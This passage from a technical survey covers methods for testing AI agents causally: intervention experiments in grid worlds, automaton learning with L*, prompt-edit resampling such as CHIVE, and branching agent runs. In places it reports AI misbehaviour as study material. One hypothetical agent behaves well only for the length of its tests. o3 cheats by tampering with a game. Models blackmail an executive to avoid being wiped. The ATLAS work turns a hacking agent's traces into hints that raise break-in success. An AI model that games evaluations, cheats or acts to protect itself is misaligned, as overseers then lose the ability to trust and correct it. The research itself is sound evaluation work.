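In the observed runs, the state of the door is a confounder that hides the key's effect on whether agent A gets the pill. Agent A gets the pill in 97.4% of the runs in which it takes the key and 98.9% of the runs in which it does not, because it almost never leaves the key behind unless the door is open. Déletang and colleagues removed the door's influence by setting each variable in turn.

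| Probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the pill, key taken by intervention | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Gets the pill, key withheld by intervention | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Takes the key, door closed by intervention | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Takes the key, door opened by intervention | 0.513 | 0.996 |

The key matters to both agents, but only agent A responds to the door. To measure the influence along the whole path, Déletang and colleagues multiply the probabilities for the two links and add up the results for "key" and "no key":

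```
f(d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d))
```

For agent A this gives:

```
f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
f(open)   = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744
```

The difference, 0.234, is the estimated effect of closing the door on the reward by way of the key. Researchers call this a path-specific effect, because it leaves out other routes, such as the fact that a closed door blocks the way. Since the agent either takes the key or does not, the same difference can be written as one link multiplied by the other:

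```
(0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513) = 0.482 × 0.485 = 0.234
```

Agent B fetches the key whatever the state of the door, so its second link is 0.998 − 0.996 = 0.002, and the product is about 0.001.

The first link, 0.482, is the average effect of the key over both states of the door, so the figure of 0.234 doesn't describe either state alone. The key matters only when the door is closed. We can separate the two states by assuming, reasonably, that agent A never gets through a closed door without the key and that it passes through an open door equally well with or without it. Agent A's observed success rates are 0.960 with the door closed and 0.995 with it open.

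| Door | Pill with key | Pill without key | Effect of the key | Effect × 0.485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.466 |
| Open | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.233 |

The averages are almost identical to the published 0.979, 0.497, 0.482 and 0.234, which suggests that the assumptions are right. When the door is closed, agent A's tendency to respond by fetching the key raises its success rate by about 47 percentage points. If it took the key only as often as it does when the door is open, it would get the pill in about 49% of those runs instead of 96%. When the door is open, the key has no effect on success.

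Closing the door therefore has two large effects on agent A that nearly cancel. It blocks the way, which would subtract about 50 points if the agent's habits stayed the same, and it makes the agent fetch the key, which adds back about 47. An analyst who looked only at the total effect, a drop from 99.5% to 96.0%, would conclude that the door hardly mattered.

Déletang and colleagues write that agent A appears to pick up the key only if the door is closed, but the table of interventions shows that it took the key in 51% of runs with the door open. Some of these pickups could be accidents, because the agent may walk over the key on its way out. In the released code, the agent and the key start on random squares in a three-by-three room, and a shortest route to the door would cross the key in a quarter of runs. Agent A picks it up twice as often, so it seems to fetch a key it does not need in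 a substantial share of runs.

Agent B's score of 33% without the key is also odd. If it walked through every open door, it should get the pill in about half the runs, as agent A does, so this score would mean that it failed at about a third of open doors. Every run in its training started with a closed door and a key to fetch, so it may not have learned what to do when the door starts open and it cannot take the key. Both agents do well in ordinary runs, and this weakness appears only under the intervention.

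### Limits of the six experiments

The simulated worlds are small enough that the analyst can list every feature that might matter. Even the room in the third experiment has only 36 squares inside its walls in the released code, and each causal model has a handful of variables with two to four values each. The records that Wijk and colleagues searched contained millions of possible causes, and the six experiments don't show how to choose three variables from that many.

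Déletang and colleagues also knew the answers in advance. They built the worlds and trained most of the agents to have, or to lack, a particular fault. They thought of pushing agent B to the other wall because they knew that its network had no memory. The experiments show that a well-chosen intervention can expose a fault that does not appear in ordinary runs. That is a fair first test of any method, but it does not show how often an analyst who did not know about the fault would think of the right intervention.

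The published probabilities have no uncertainty intervals, which matters in at least one case. Agent A reached the pill in 53.6% of runs when the pill was placed on the left. If that figure comes from 1,000 rollouts, the 95% interval is about 50.5% to 56.7%, which would be weak evidence that the pill slightly influences the agent. If it comes from 250 rollouts, the interval is about 47% to 60%, which is consistent with an agent that ignores the pill. The released notebook uses only 100 rollouts and plain frequencies, so its estimates are even less precise.

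Finally, each question took a lot of work, because someone had to build a suitable world, choose the variables, draw the arrows, program the interventions and interpret the results. The experiments also required a simulator that can save and restore everything, including the agent's memory. The released code supports only one family of grid worlds, so studying an agent elsewhere would mean rewriting much of it.

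### Later and related work

DeepMind (2022) later described causal experiments to test whether a system contains an agent at all. It defined an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when someone changes how its actions influence the world. To apply this definition, the experimenter has to intervene on the link between actions and their consequences, whereas Déletang and colleagues mostly changed what the agent saw or where it stood.

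In *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world to build a causal model of itself by sending messages to itself across time. Having the agent explain itself could save the analyst much of the work, but the method requires control over the agent's training, so it does not help with an agent that somebody else has already built.

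Related work, already under way when the six experiments appeared, starts from the task instead of the trained agent. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, shares two authors with the six experiments and uses causal diagrams to work out which changes in the environment would affect an optimal decision. Trained agents are not always optimal. In the example of the key and the door, if an unnecessary detour wastes time, the best policy is to check the door before fetching the key, yet agent B fetches the key regardless. A diagram of the task can suggest what to test, but the analyst still needs an experiment to learn what a particular agent responds to.

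The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, which studies agents in a larger simulated world, argues that reward and other simple scores give an incomplete picture of what an agent has learned. It borrows methods that neuroscientists developed for studying animals and analyses the agent's neural activity as well as its behaviour, so it goes beyond a black-box analysis. Other researchers have tried to reduce the labour of testing by letting an algorithm choose the inputs.

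## Learning a full behavioural model by automated queries

In the six simulator experiments, a person designed each intervention to answer one question. An algorithm can instead choose the experiments and continue until it has a model that covers every possible sequence of a few chosen inputs. The oldest version of this problem treats the agent as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states. The machine's current state and next input determine its output and next state.

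### Why the experimenter needs a limit on the number of states

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it.

A finite set of tests cannot alone establish how an agent will always behave, because another machine could behave identically up to the length of the longest test and differently afterwards. Suppose an agent has complied with every request in a series of tests, the longest of which had 1,000 inputs. An agent that counts its inputs and refuses everything from the 1,001st onwards would have given the same results. The counter needs about 1,000 extra states, but the experimenter has no grounds to rule them out.

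The construction fails if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states. Two machines of this size have at most 2n states between them, which can be grouped by how they respond to input sequences of length L. At L = 0 all the states belong to one group. Each time L increases by one, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be at most 2n groups, and therefore at most 2n − 1 splits, so any difference in the machines' behaviour must appear within 2n − 1 inputs. An experimenter who can restart the machine could therefore identify its behaviour by trying every sequence of that length.

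With two possible inputs, this takes 8 sequences for n = 2, but 524,288 for n = 10 and about 550 billion for n = 20. Choosing tests more cleverly doesn't always help. An agent that misbehaves only after one particular sequence of 20 inputs needs little more than 20 states, but there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of that length, and each test that doesn't trigger the misbehaviour rules out only one of them.

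### The L* algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can identify any finite-state machine exactly if it can also ask a second type of question. Her algorithm, L*, uses two:

- A **membership query** gives the machine one input sequence and records a yes-or-no response.
- An **equivalence query** proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposal and the real machine disagree.

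L* keeps the responses in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of inputs, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the response after both. L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state until a test separates them. *Learning Automata* (2024) describes the two checks L* makes before it proposes a machine. The table must be closed, meaning one more input from any listed state leads to a row that matches a listed state. It must also be consistent, meaning two listed sequences with identical rows still have identical rows after the same further input. If the first check fails, L* lists a new state, and if the second fails, it adds a column.

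An invented agent accepts two inputs, a request (r) and a warning (w). It complies with requests until someone warns it, then refuses them. For each cell, the analyst restarts the agent, gives it the sequence, makes one further request and records the response. L* starts with the empty sequence as its only listed state and tests each input from there.

| Inputs so far | Response to a further request |
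|---|---|
| None | Complies |
| r | Complies |
| w | Refuses |

The row for w matches no listed state, so L* lists it as a second state and tests what follows it. The agent also refuses after wr and after ww, so both rows match w, and the table is closed and consistent. L* proposes this machine:

| State | After a request | After a warning | Response to a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | Not warned | Warned | Complies |
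| Warned | Warned | Warned | Refuses |

The proposal is correct, and it took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

Now suppose the agent refuses only after a second warning. It complies in all three rows of the first table, so L* proposes a machine with one state that always complies. The equivalence query must then return a counterexample such as ww. L* then lists w and ww. The agent complies both at the start and after w, but one more warning makes it refuse only in the second case. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds a column.

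| Inputs so far | Request now | Request after one more warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | Complies |
| w | Complies | Refuses |
| ww | Refuses | Refuses |

The rows for r, wr, wwr and www each match one of these three, so L* proposes a three-state model, which is correct. It uses 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries in total.

If every answer is correct, L* always finishes with the smallest machine that matches the agent. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) give limits on the cost of one version, for m states, k inputs and counterexamples of up to n inputs:

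```
equivalence queries  ≤  m
membership queries   ≤  m²(1 + k) + m log n
```

The first limit holds because every wrong proposal reveals at least one new state. For 20 states, two possible inputs and counterexamples up to 1,000 inputs long, the second limit is about 1,400, compared with 550 billion for the exhaustive search.

### Why the learned machine is causal

Each membership query is an intervention on the whole input sequence, which rules out confounders. The finished machine therefore predicts the agent's behaviour under do(any sequence).

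Suppose people ordinarily receive warnings only after making rude requests. A log would then show refusals after both rudeness and warnings. If the analyst lists polite requests, rude requests and warnings as separate inputs, L* tries each of them from every state it has found, including a warning without any rudeness. Causal states estimated from a log lack this protection against confounding, as in the earlier example of the key and the bell. For an agent without randomness, the analyst can also use the learned machine to answer counterfactual questions, by changing one input in a recorded sequence and following the machine from there.

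The quality of the result depends on the list of inputs. "Warning" is a high-level variable, and if some wordings stop the agent and others don't, the same query will give conflicting answers. Randomness in the agent's responses causes a similar problem, since L* requires a sequence to produce the same response every time. An analyst could run each sequence 30 times and record the majority response, but this takes 30 times as many runs, and the majority is unreliable when the agent refuses about half the time.

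### The weak point is the equivalence query

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real black box, because that would require already knowing the machine. Analysts use tests instead. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with approximate identification by random sampling.

If a proposed machine is wrong on more than 1% of the sequences that the analyst samples from, 299 random tests have less than a 5% chance of missing the error. Reaching the same confidence for an error on one sequence in a million takes about three million tests. These confidence levels apply only to sequences drawn in the same way. If one sampled sequence in 1,000 contains two warnings, 299 tests have a 74% chance of missing the refusals of the agent that refuses after a second warning. In that case, L* would return the machine that always complies.

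An analyst can avoid random sampling by assuming that the agent has at most a few more states than the proposed model. Under that assumption, certain sets of tests catch every error, but each extra state allowed multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs. With 50 kinds of input, allowing for three extra states instead of one takes about 2,500 times as many tests. A language model can recall almost any detail of a long conversation, so a small limit on extra states is credible only if the analyst studies one narrow behaviour.

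Even the membership queries can be impractical. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates a live user interface. It proposes learning from 2 to 10 recorded runs instead, by identifying the states that every successful run must pass through. This requires no interaction with the system, but it lacks the interventions that made the L* machine causal.

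### The Agent Assessment Module

An agent that moves objects needs a different type of model, because every arrangement of the objects would count as a separate state. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) analyses the Agent Assessment Module, a program that learns one rule for each of an agent's actions. Each rule lists the action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out.

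The agent supplies the names of its actions. The user supplies a vocabulary of true-or-false statements, such as "truck t is at place l", and a way to check each one. The module then asks plan outcome queries. For each query, it chooses a starting situation and a short plan, and the agent carries out the plan in a simulator. The answer is the number of steps completed and the final situation. Each query therefore intervenes on both the starting situation and the actions.

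Verma and Srivastava use the example of a robot with one action, driving a truck from a source to a destination. Four statements might matter: the truck is at the source, the truck is at the destination, the source is blue, and the destination is blue. A rule for the action specifies whether each statement must be true, must be false or can be either before the robot drives, and whether driving makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. That gives nine possibilities for each statement and 9^4 = 6,561 candidate rules. If the only actual requirement is that the truck is at the source, four queries are enough to find the rule.

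| Query | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at the source, neither place blue | It drives, and the truck is now only at the destination | 64 |
| Truck at the source, both places blue | It drives, and the colours stay the same | 4 |
| Truck at a third place | It cannot drive | 2 |
| Truck at the source, which is also the destination | It drives | 1 |

The first answer, for instance, removes every rule that requires a blue source, because the robot has just driven from one that was not blue. The actual algorithm considers one part of a rule at a time instead of listing all the candidates, and uses a planning program to find a query on which the remaining options predict different outcomes.

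Verma and Srivastava tested the method on agents from ten standard planning problems. The simplest problem, with three actions, required 17 queries, and the card game FreeCell, with ten actions, required 535. No plan had more than three steps. They also tried two simulators that show each situation as a picture, using classifiers to turn the pictures into statements. The module learned the correct model of both, using an average of 201 queries for the box-pushing game Sokoban and 252 for a game called Doors.

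The comparison program, FAMA, learns from recorded runs and was given random runs of three steps. It sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more runs arrived, so it was hard to know when to stop. Such a learner can conclude that the source must be blue if every source in its records was blue. It can also miss a real condition. If every recorded journey stayed within one city, the records cannot show whether the truck can leave it.

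Verma and Srivastava prove that the learned model contains exactly the causal relationships in the agent's true model. The proof assumes that the agent does not change during the test, that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the module can observe the whole situation, and that the vocabulary can express the true rules. Few language-model agents meet these conditions.

The rules also leave out what the agent chooses to do. The module gives the agent a plan to carry out, so the module learns when the agent can pick up an apple and what happens if it does. An agent that prefers green apples and one that prefers red could have identical rules. An L* machine describes what the agent does when it isn't given a plan.

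With a second type of query, in which the agent names the precondition that made a step fail, only two queries per action would be needed. But the agent would have to know its own rules, or find them by trying the action in every possible situation, which is much harder than carrying out a plan.

### Machines and programs from language-model agents

Much recent work on language-model agents learns from finished runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built finite-state machines from twelve public collections of such runs, including software repair and customer service. They first reduced each message to a label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and then merged all the points in the runs that followed the same label, so the machine's state is just the most recent label. The machines had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second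 to build.

These machines are small because they always have one state per label plus a starting state, so their size does not show that the agents are simple. Cho and colleagues measure accuracy mainly by replay fitness, the share of steps in new runs that the machine allows, and report values of 0.997 or higher. A machine can score this well and still fail to predict behaviour, as the agent that refuses after a warning shows. Its runs contain four labels: request, warning, compliance and refusal. Both compliance and refusal sometimes follow a request, so the machine allows both after every request, whether or not a warning came first. It would replay every real run perfectly but could not predict any refusal. The machines are not completely permissive, however. On the collections Cho and colleagues tested, they rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones.

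In a harder test, the machines' statistics helped to predict which runs would fail, with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 would rank every failing run above every successful one. This makes them useful for monitoring, though they may not show what causes a failure. Cho and colleagues also accept that examples of behaviour alone are not enough to identify the machine that generated them. Their method drops most transitions that occur only once in the data, which removes noise but could also remove the only record of an agent doing something dangerous.

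They also report that one machine, built from the runs of four language models on the same tasks, replays each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of steps more than the model does. This evidence is weak, because a machine built from all four sets of runs would include each model's patterns of steps even if those patterns were quite different.

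Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, keep more of the history. They recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, 20 times each. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computers' replies into categories, and an algorithm called Alergia merged points in the runs only when what followed them was statistically similar. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

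On one computer, the agent discovered that it could run any command as administrator. It used this to take control immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why the agent delayed. The percentage is also imprecise. If all 20 runs reached that point, 30% is six runs, and the 95% interval is roughly 15% to 52%.

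The researchers tested whether the chains contain useful knowledge by turning them into hints for a smaller model, ministral-8b. The model broke into the computers in 3 of 60 attempts without hints and in 17 of 60 with hints that the system updated as it went. Three simpler types of hint produced 1, 5 and 5 successes, so most of the gain depended on how the system delivered the knowledge.

A program can express patterns that would otherwise take a very large number of states. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each language model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 computer opponents, making 90,000 choices in total. The tool AlphaEvolve then used another language model to write and revise short Python programs to predict those choices, favouring programs that were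 simple and accurate on held-out games.

The best programs predicted play much better than a model that economists had designed for people, and matched or beat a neural network trained on the same choices. Among the programs that were almost as accurate as the best, the simplest one for human players counts how often the opponent has played each move. The simplest one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counts how often each move follows each previous move, which could explain why Gemini won more often than people did.

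Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and do not claim that they are the true mechanism. Many programs of different complexity fitted about equally well. The researchers chose the opponents, so the data are partly experimental, but AlphaEvolve did not select new games to distinguish between the programs that fitted well. An analyst could distinguish between two programs by finding a sequence of opponent moves on which they disagree and playing it against the model, which is what an equivalence query does in L*.

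### Methods that also read the network

All of these methods can work without the network's internals, but some well-known ways of extracting machines and rules cannot. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav ran L* on networks that read a sequence one item at a time. They used the network's outputs to answer membership queries. To answer equivalence queries, they divided the network's internal states into regions, treated the regions as a second machine, and looked for sequences that this machine and the proposed one classified differently. This method finds counterexamples that random tests can miss, but it requires access to the internal states.

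In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) forced the memory of game-playing agents into a small set of discrete values and read a finite-state machine directly from those values. One agent that played Pong perfectly needed only three memory states. These states correspond to values in the network's memory, whereas the states that L* finds are only groups of input histories with the same consequences.

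## Experiments on language models by editing prompts and resampling

Language models rarely give the consistent responses that L* requires, so an analyst measures a behaviour rate instead, which is the share of repeated samples, under fixed conditions, in which a stated behaviour occurs. The analyst then makes a prompt edit, a change to one feature of the input, and checks whether the rate moves. The procedure has five steps:

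1. Write a yes/no question that defines the behaviour and that a reader can answer from a single response.
2. Sample the model many times on the original prompt and count the responses for which the answer is yes.
3. Change one feature of the prompt.
4. Sample the same number of responses to the edited prompt and ask the same question about each.
5. Compare the two rates.

The question has to stay fixed, because an analyst who could revise it after reading the new responses could make almost any edit appear to work.

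### The CHIVE pipeline

The investigator that renamed the parameters of randomNum is part of CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026. It automates the whole procedure in four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and one full run used 4,714 of them.
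2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes the yes/no question, which never changes afterwards.
3. **Investigate.** Opus proposes causes and runs about 10 to 15 prompt edits, some of them meant to refute rival explanations. After each edit, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes/no question for 30 new responses.
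4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues average five scores and keep investigations that reach 8.

They call the judge independent, but it is also Opus 4.6, so it may share the investigator's blind spots.

The function randomNum multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, which is why randomNum(10, 2) returns 2 to 11. The parameter called max is therefore a multiplier and not a maximum. The table shows the renaming that cut Gemma's errors from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, alongside some of the investigator's other edits:

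| Parameter names or other edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max and min (original) | 87% |
| a and b | 3% |
| multiplier and offset | 10% |
| range and offset | 20% |
| upper and lower | 57% |
| max and min, with a comment explaining what each does | 73% |
| max and min, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters a and b also removes every hint about what they are for. But the error still almost disappears with the descriptive names "multiplier" and "offset", so removing those hints is not what prevents it.

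Some causes are hard to guess from the response alone. In another investigation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a channel the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt as the default value for a different tool, and when the investigator changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. Someone who saw only the response might have thought Gemma chose the channel because xqc is a famous streamer.

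Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change is at most 15 points. They leave out edits in between. The request to find bugs cut the error rate by 44 points, which falls in that middle range, but the investigator still listed it as evidence against the idea that Gemma notices the bug and avoids mentioning it. Although the error persisted, a request that halves the error rate deserves a follow-up, perhaps with a prompt that asks Gemma to check its arithmetic but doesn't mention bugs.

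The thresholds also favour behaviour with one dominant cause. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that no edit can lower a 30% rate by 50 points. A cause that contributes 10 points counts as making no difference.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims about edits, two that worked and two that did not. Three filters then remove claims for which:

- the explanation is vague, such as a loose association between several story elements and a character's name;
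- the result does not recur when another AI agent makes the edit again from a description of its intent;
- the edit changed more than one thing.

The second and third filters each kept about 90% of the claims that reached them. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering. The first filter removed most of the others, and at that stage Karvonen and colleagues also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The remaining claims are therefore weak evidence of how often a model's odd behaviour has a clear cause.

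An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models: 20 cents for screening, 96 cents for the experiments and 75 cents for verification. This excludes the cost of running the model under study. A version with 10 responses per rate, fewer experiments and a single judge score costs about 90 cents. Karvonen and colleagues used the cheaper version to train models to predict their own behaviour and the full version to test interpretability tools.

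### How many samples are enough

If the true rates before and after an edit are p₁ and p₂, and the analyst takes n samples on each side, the 95% margin on the measured difference is roughly

```
1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )
```

This is largest when both rates are 50%.

| Samples on each side | Largest margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points |
| 30 | 25 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points |

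Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The formula is less reliable near 0% and 100%, where analysts often use a Wilson interval, which never extends below 0% or above 100%. Combining the Wilson intervals for 26 of 30 and 1 of 30 puts the true fall in Gemma's error rate between about 62 and 92 percentage points, so the renaming clearly had a large effect.

The comment explaining the parameters lowered the measured rate from 87% to 73%, and the investigator concluded that it barely helped. But by the same calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 7-point rise to a 33-point fall.

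The two CHIVE thresholds are therefore not equally reliable. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 samples each with and without the edit, the measured rates will differ by 50 points or more in about one in 7,400 experiments. With 10 samples each, this will happen in about one in 24. The threshold for "no difference" is less reliable even with 30 samples each. If an edit lowers the true rate from 50% to 25%, the measured rates will still differ by 15 points or less in about a fifth of experiments.

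Testing more edits makes it more likely that an ineffective one will appear to work. If 15 ineffective edits each have a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. The edit with the largest measured effect also probably looks stronger than it is, because it ranked first partly by luck. An analyst should repeat that edit with new samples and report the second result.

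The original prompt also needs new samples after screening, because CHIVE compares every edit with the same 30 responses that led the screener to pick the behaviour. A behaviour with a true rate of 20% will reach the required 30% in about 13% of batches of this size. If the screener picks a behaviour because of such a batch, its rate will tend to be lower in the next batch even if the edit has no effect.

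If a behaviour never occurs in n samples, its true rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so p ≈ 3/n
```

If an agent misbehaves in none of 30 samples, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples without misbehaviour. As with random tests of a learned machine, these bounds cover only the inputs sampled, which here means a single prompt.

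### Causes that hide one another

Suppose a coding agent often submits its work without running the tests. Its prompt says that the deadline is tight and that the tests are slow, and either remark alone is enough to make the agent skip the tests.

| Share of runs without tests | Note about slow tests | No note |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90% | 88% |
| No deadline | 88% | 5% |

Removing only the deadline lowers the rate by 2 points, and so does removing only the note. Removing both lowers it by 85 points, because either one can produce the behaviour alone. Testing them only one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

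A full factorial design avoids this mistake by testing every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how a prompt's format, persona and urgency jointly affect code, defines the interaction as the actual result minus the result that we would expect if the separate effects simply added up. Here each remark alone raises the rate from 5% to 88%, an effect of 83 points:

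```
interaction = 90 − (5 + 83 + 83) = −81
```

An interaction of zero would mean that the remarks' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. This one is strongly negative because the second remark adds almost nothing once the first is present.

Analysts often summarise a factorial experiment by main effects. The main effect of the deadline is the average of its effects with and without the note, which is (2 + 83)/2 = 42.5 points. This is far from the effect in either condition, so it is safer to publish all four rates. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, also distinguishes main effects from the separate effects of each treatment, which differ from the main effects when the treatments interact.

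The names in randomNum interact in the opposite way.

| Wrong answers | Second parameter "min" | Second parameter neutral |
|---|---|---|
| First parameter "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First parameter "a" | 17% | 3% |

Gemma needs both names to make the error at a high rate, and the interaction is 87 − (3 + 4 + 14) = +66. Changing one name at a time lowers the rate by 70 or 80 points. Each name looks almost entirely responsible, and the two falls add up to far more than the 84 points that the names produce together. (The table is not a perfect factorial, since the neutral second name was "offset" in the top row and "b" in the bottom row.)

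The number of responses a full design needs grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, which require 30,720 responses at 30 per combination. The interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four uncertain rates. With 30 samples for each rate, its margin of error can reach 36 percentage points.

To test fewer conditions, the analyst can remove each feature in turn from the original prompt, then remove all of them and restore each one by itself. Removal identifies features that the behaviour needs, such as "max" and "min", and restoration identifies features that are enough to produce it by themselves, such as the deadline. Ten features require 22 conditions, including the full and stripped prompts. This method can still miss causes that show up only in intermediate combinations.

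In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found causes that mask one another's effects in a more realistic setting. They asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review revealing that the main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%. Other single edits lowered it by about 10 points or hardly at all, and only a combination of edits lowered it to about 3%.

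Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it produced a clear fall once the researchers removed several other motives. Under CHIVE's thresholds, none of these single edits would count as changing the behaviour. The 30-point fall is in the middle range that CHIVE discards, and the 10-point falls would count as no difference.

### Branching a run at a chosen step

An agent's behaviour can depend on what happened during the run as well as on its prompt. An analyst can test this by branching the run at a chosen step, as in the simulator experiments, and resampling the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five changes an analyst can make at that step: resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or continue the run with a different model.

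The text so far fixes the probabilities of what a language model writes next. Given the same preceding text, a sentence therefore has the same effect on the continuation whether the model wrote it or the analyst inserted it, and the analyst does not need to worry about a hidden common cause of the sentence and the continuation. For an agent with tools, each new continuation must also start from the same files and outside services. Shah used simulated tools because rerunning a real one can have consequences, such as paying a refund twice.

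Resampling a step is complicated because every later step changes too. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and writes a confirmation. Whatever the lookup returns, the agent decides to give a refund 60% of the time. It gave one in the run being studied.

| Step | Refund rate if sampling restarts before this step | Refund rate if sampling restarts after it | Difference |
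|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Decide on the refund | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Restarting before the lookup prevents the refund in 40% of branches, even though the lookup is irrelevant, because the agent also makes its later decision again. Comparing restarts before and after a step isolates that step's contribution. Shah instead blames the latest step at which a restart still makes a detectable difference, and both methods identify the decision as the cause of the refund.

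In a January 2026 report, Gerson and Aditya applied the before-and-after comparison to agents playing a form of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The agents could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. The companies that run these models do not let outsiders restart a response halfway through, so the researchers restarted between whole actions, taking 20 samples before and 20 after each one.

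In runs where OpenAI's model o3 cheated, its attempt to read the opponent's source code raised the chance of cheating the most. The attempt failed with an error message, so o3 cannot have learned anything from the code. In a run where o3 paid for a hint, it started a practice game instead of looking at the code. Over those actions, the share of branches that chose the hint over cheating rose from about 50% to 80%.

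Gerson and Aditya call this moderate evidence. They branched only four runs, and with 20 samples on each side the margin of error can reach 31 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in all four runs, which strengthens the evidence, but GPT-5 did not show it. They also could not explain why a failed attempt to read the code would lead to cheating.

### Replacing sentences in the reasoning

Researchers can analyse a model's behaviour in finer detail when they can edit its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be wiped and can blackmail the executive responsible. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning.

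A model often brings back an idea after someone deletes it, so the researchers kept resampling until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the text, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other category. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes/no outcome near 50%. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

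These results concern only what the models wrote, and other factors might also have made them protect themselves. Their prompt included the instruction about pursuing goals, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that removing this instruction sharply reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1. The instruction could matter a great deal in the four models too, even if the sentences about survival do not.

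Macar and colleagues also compared two ways to insert a thought, such as a doubt about the plan. They either added a sentence written by hand or sampled the model until it produced a sentence with the required meaning. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. The handwritten sentences barely changed the final blackmail rate, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100% for some types of thought. An analyst who tried only handwritten doubts could wrongly conclude that doubt has no effect on the model's behaviour.

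In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a second model write a contradiction of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, then let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning on factual questions mostly does not determine the answer.

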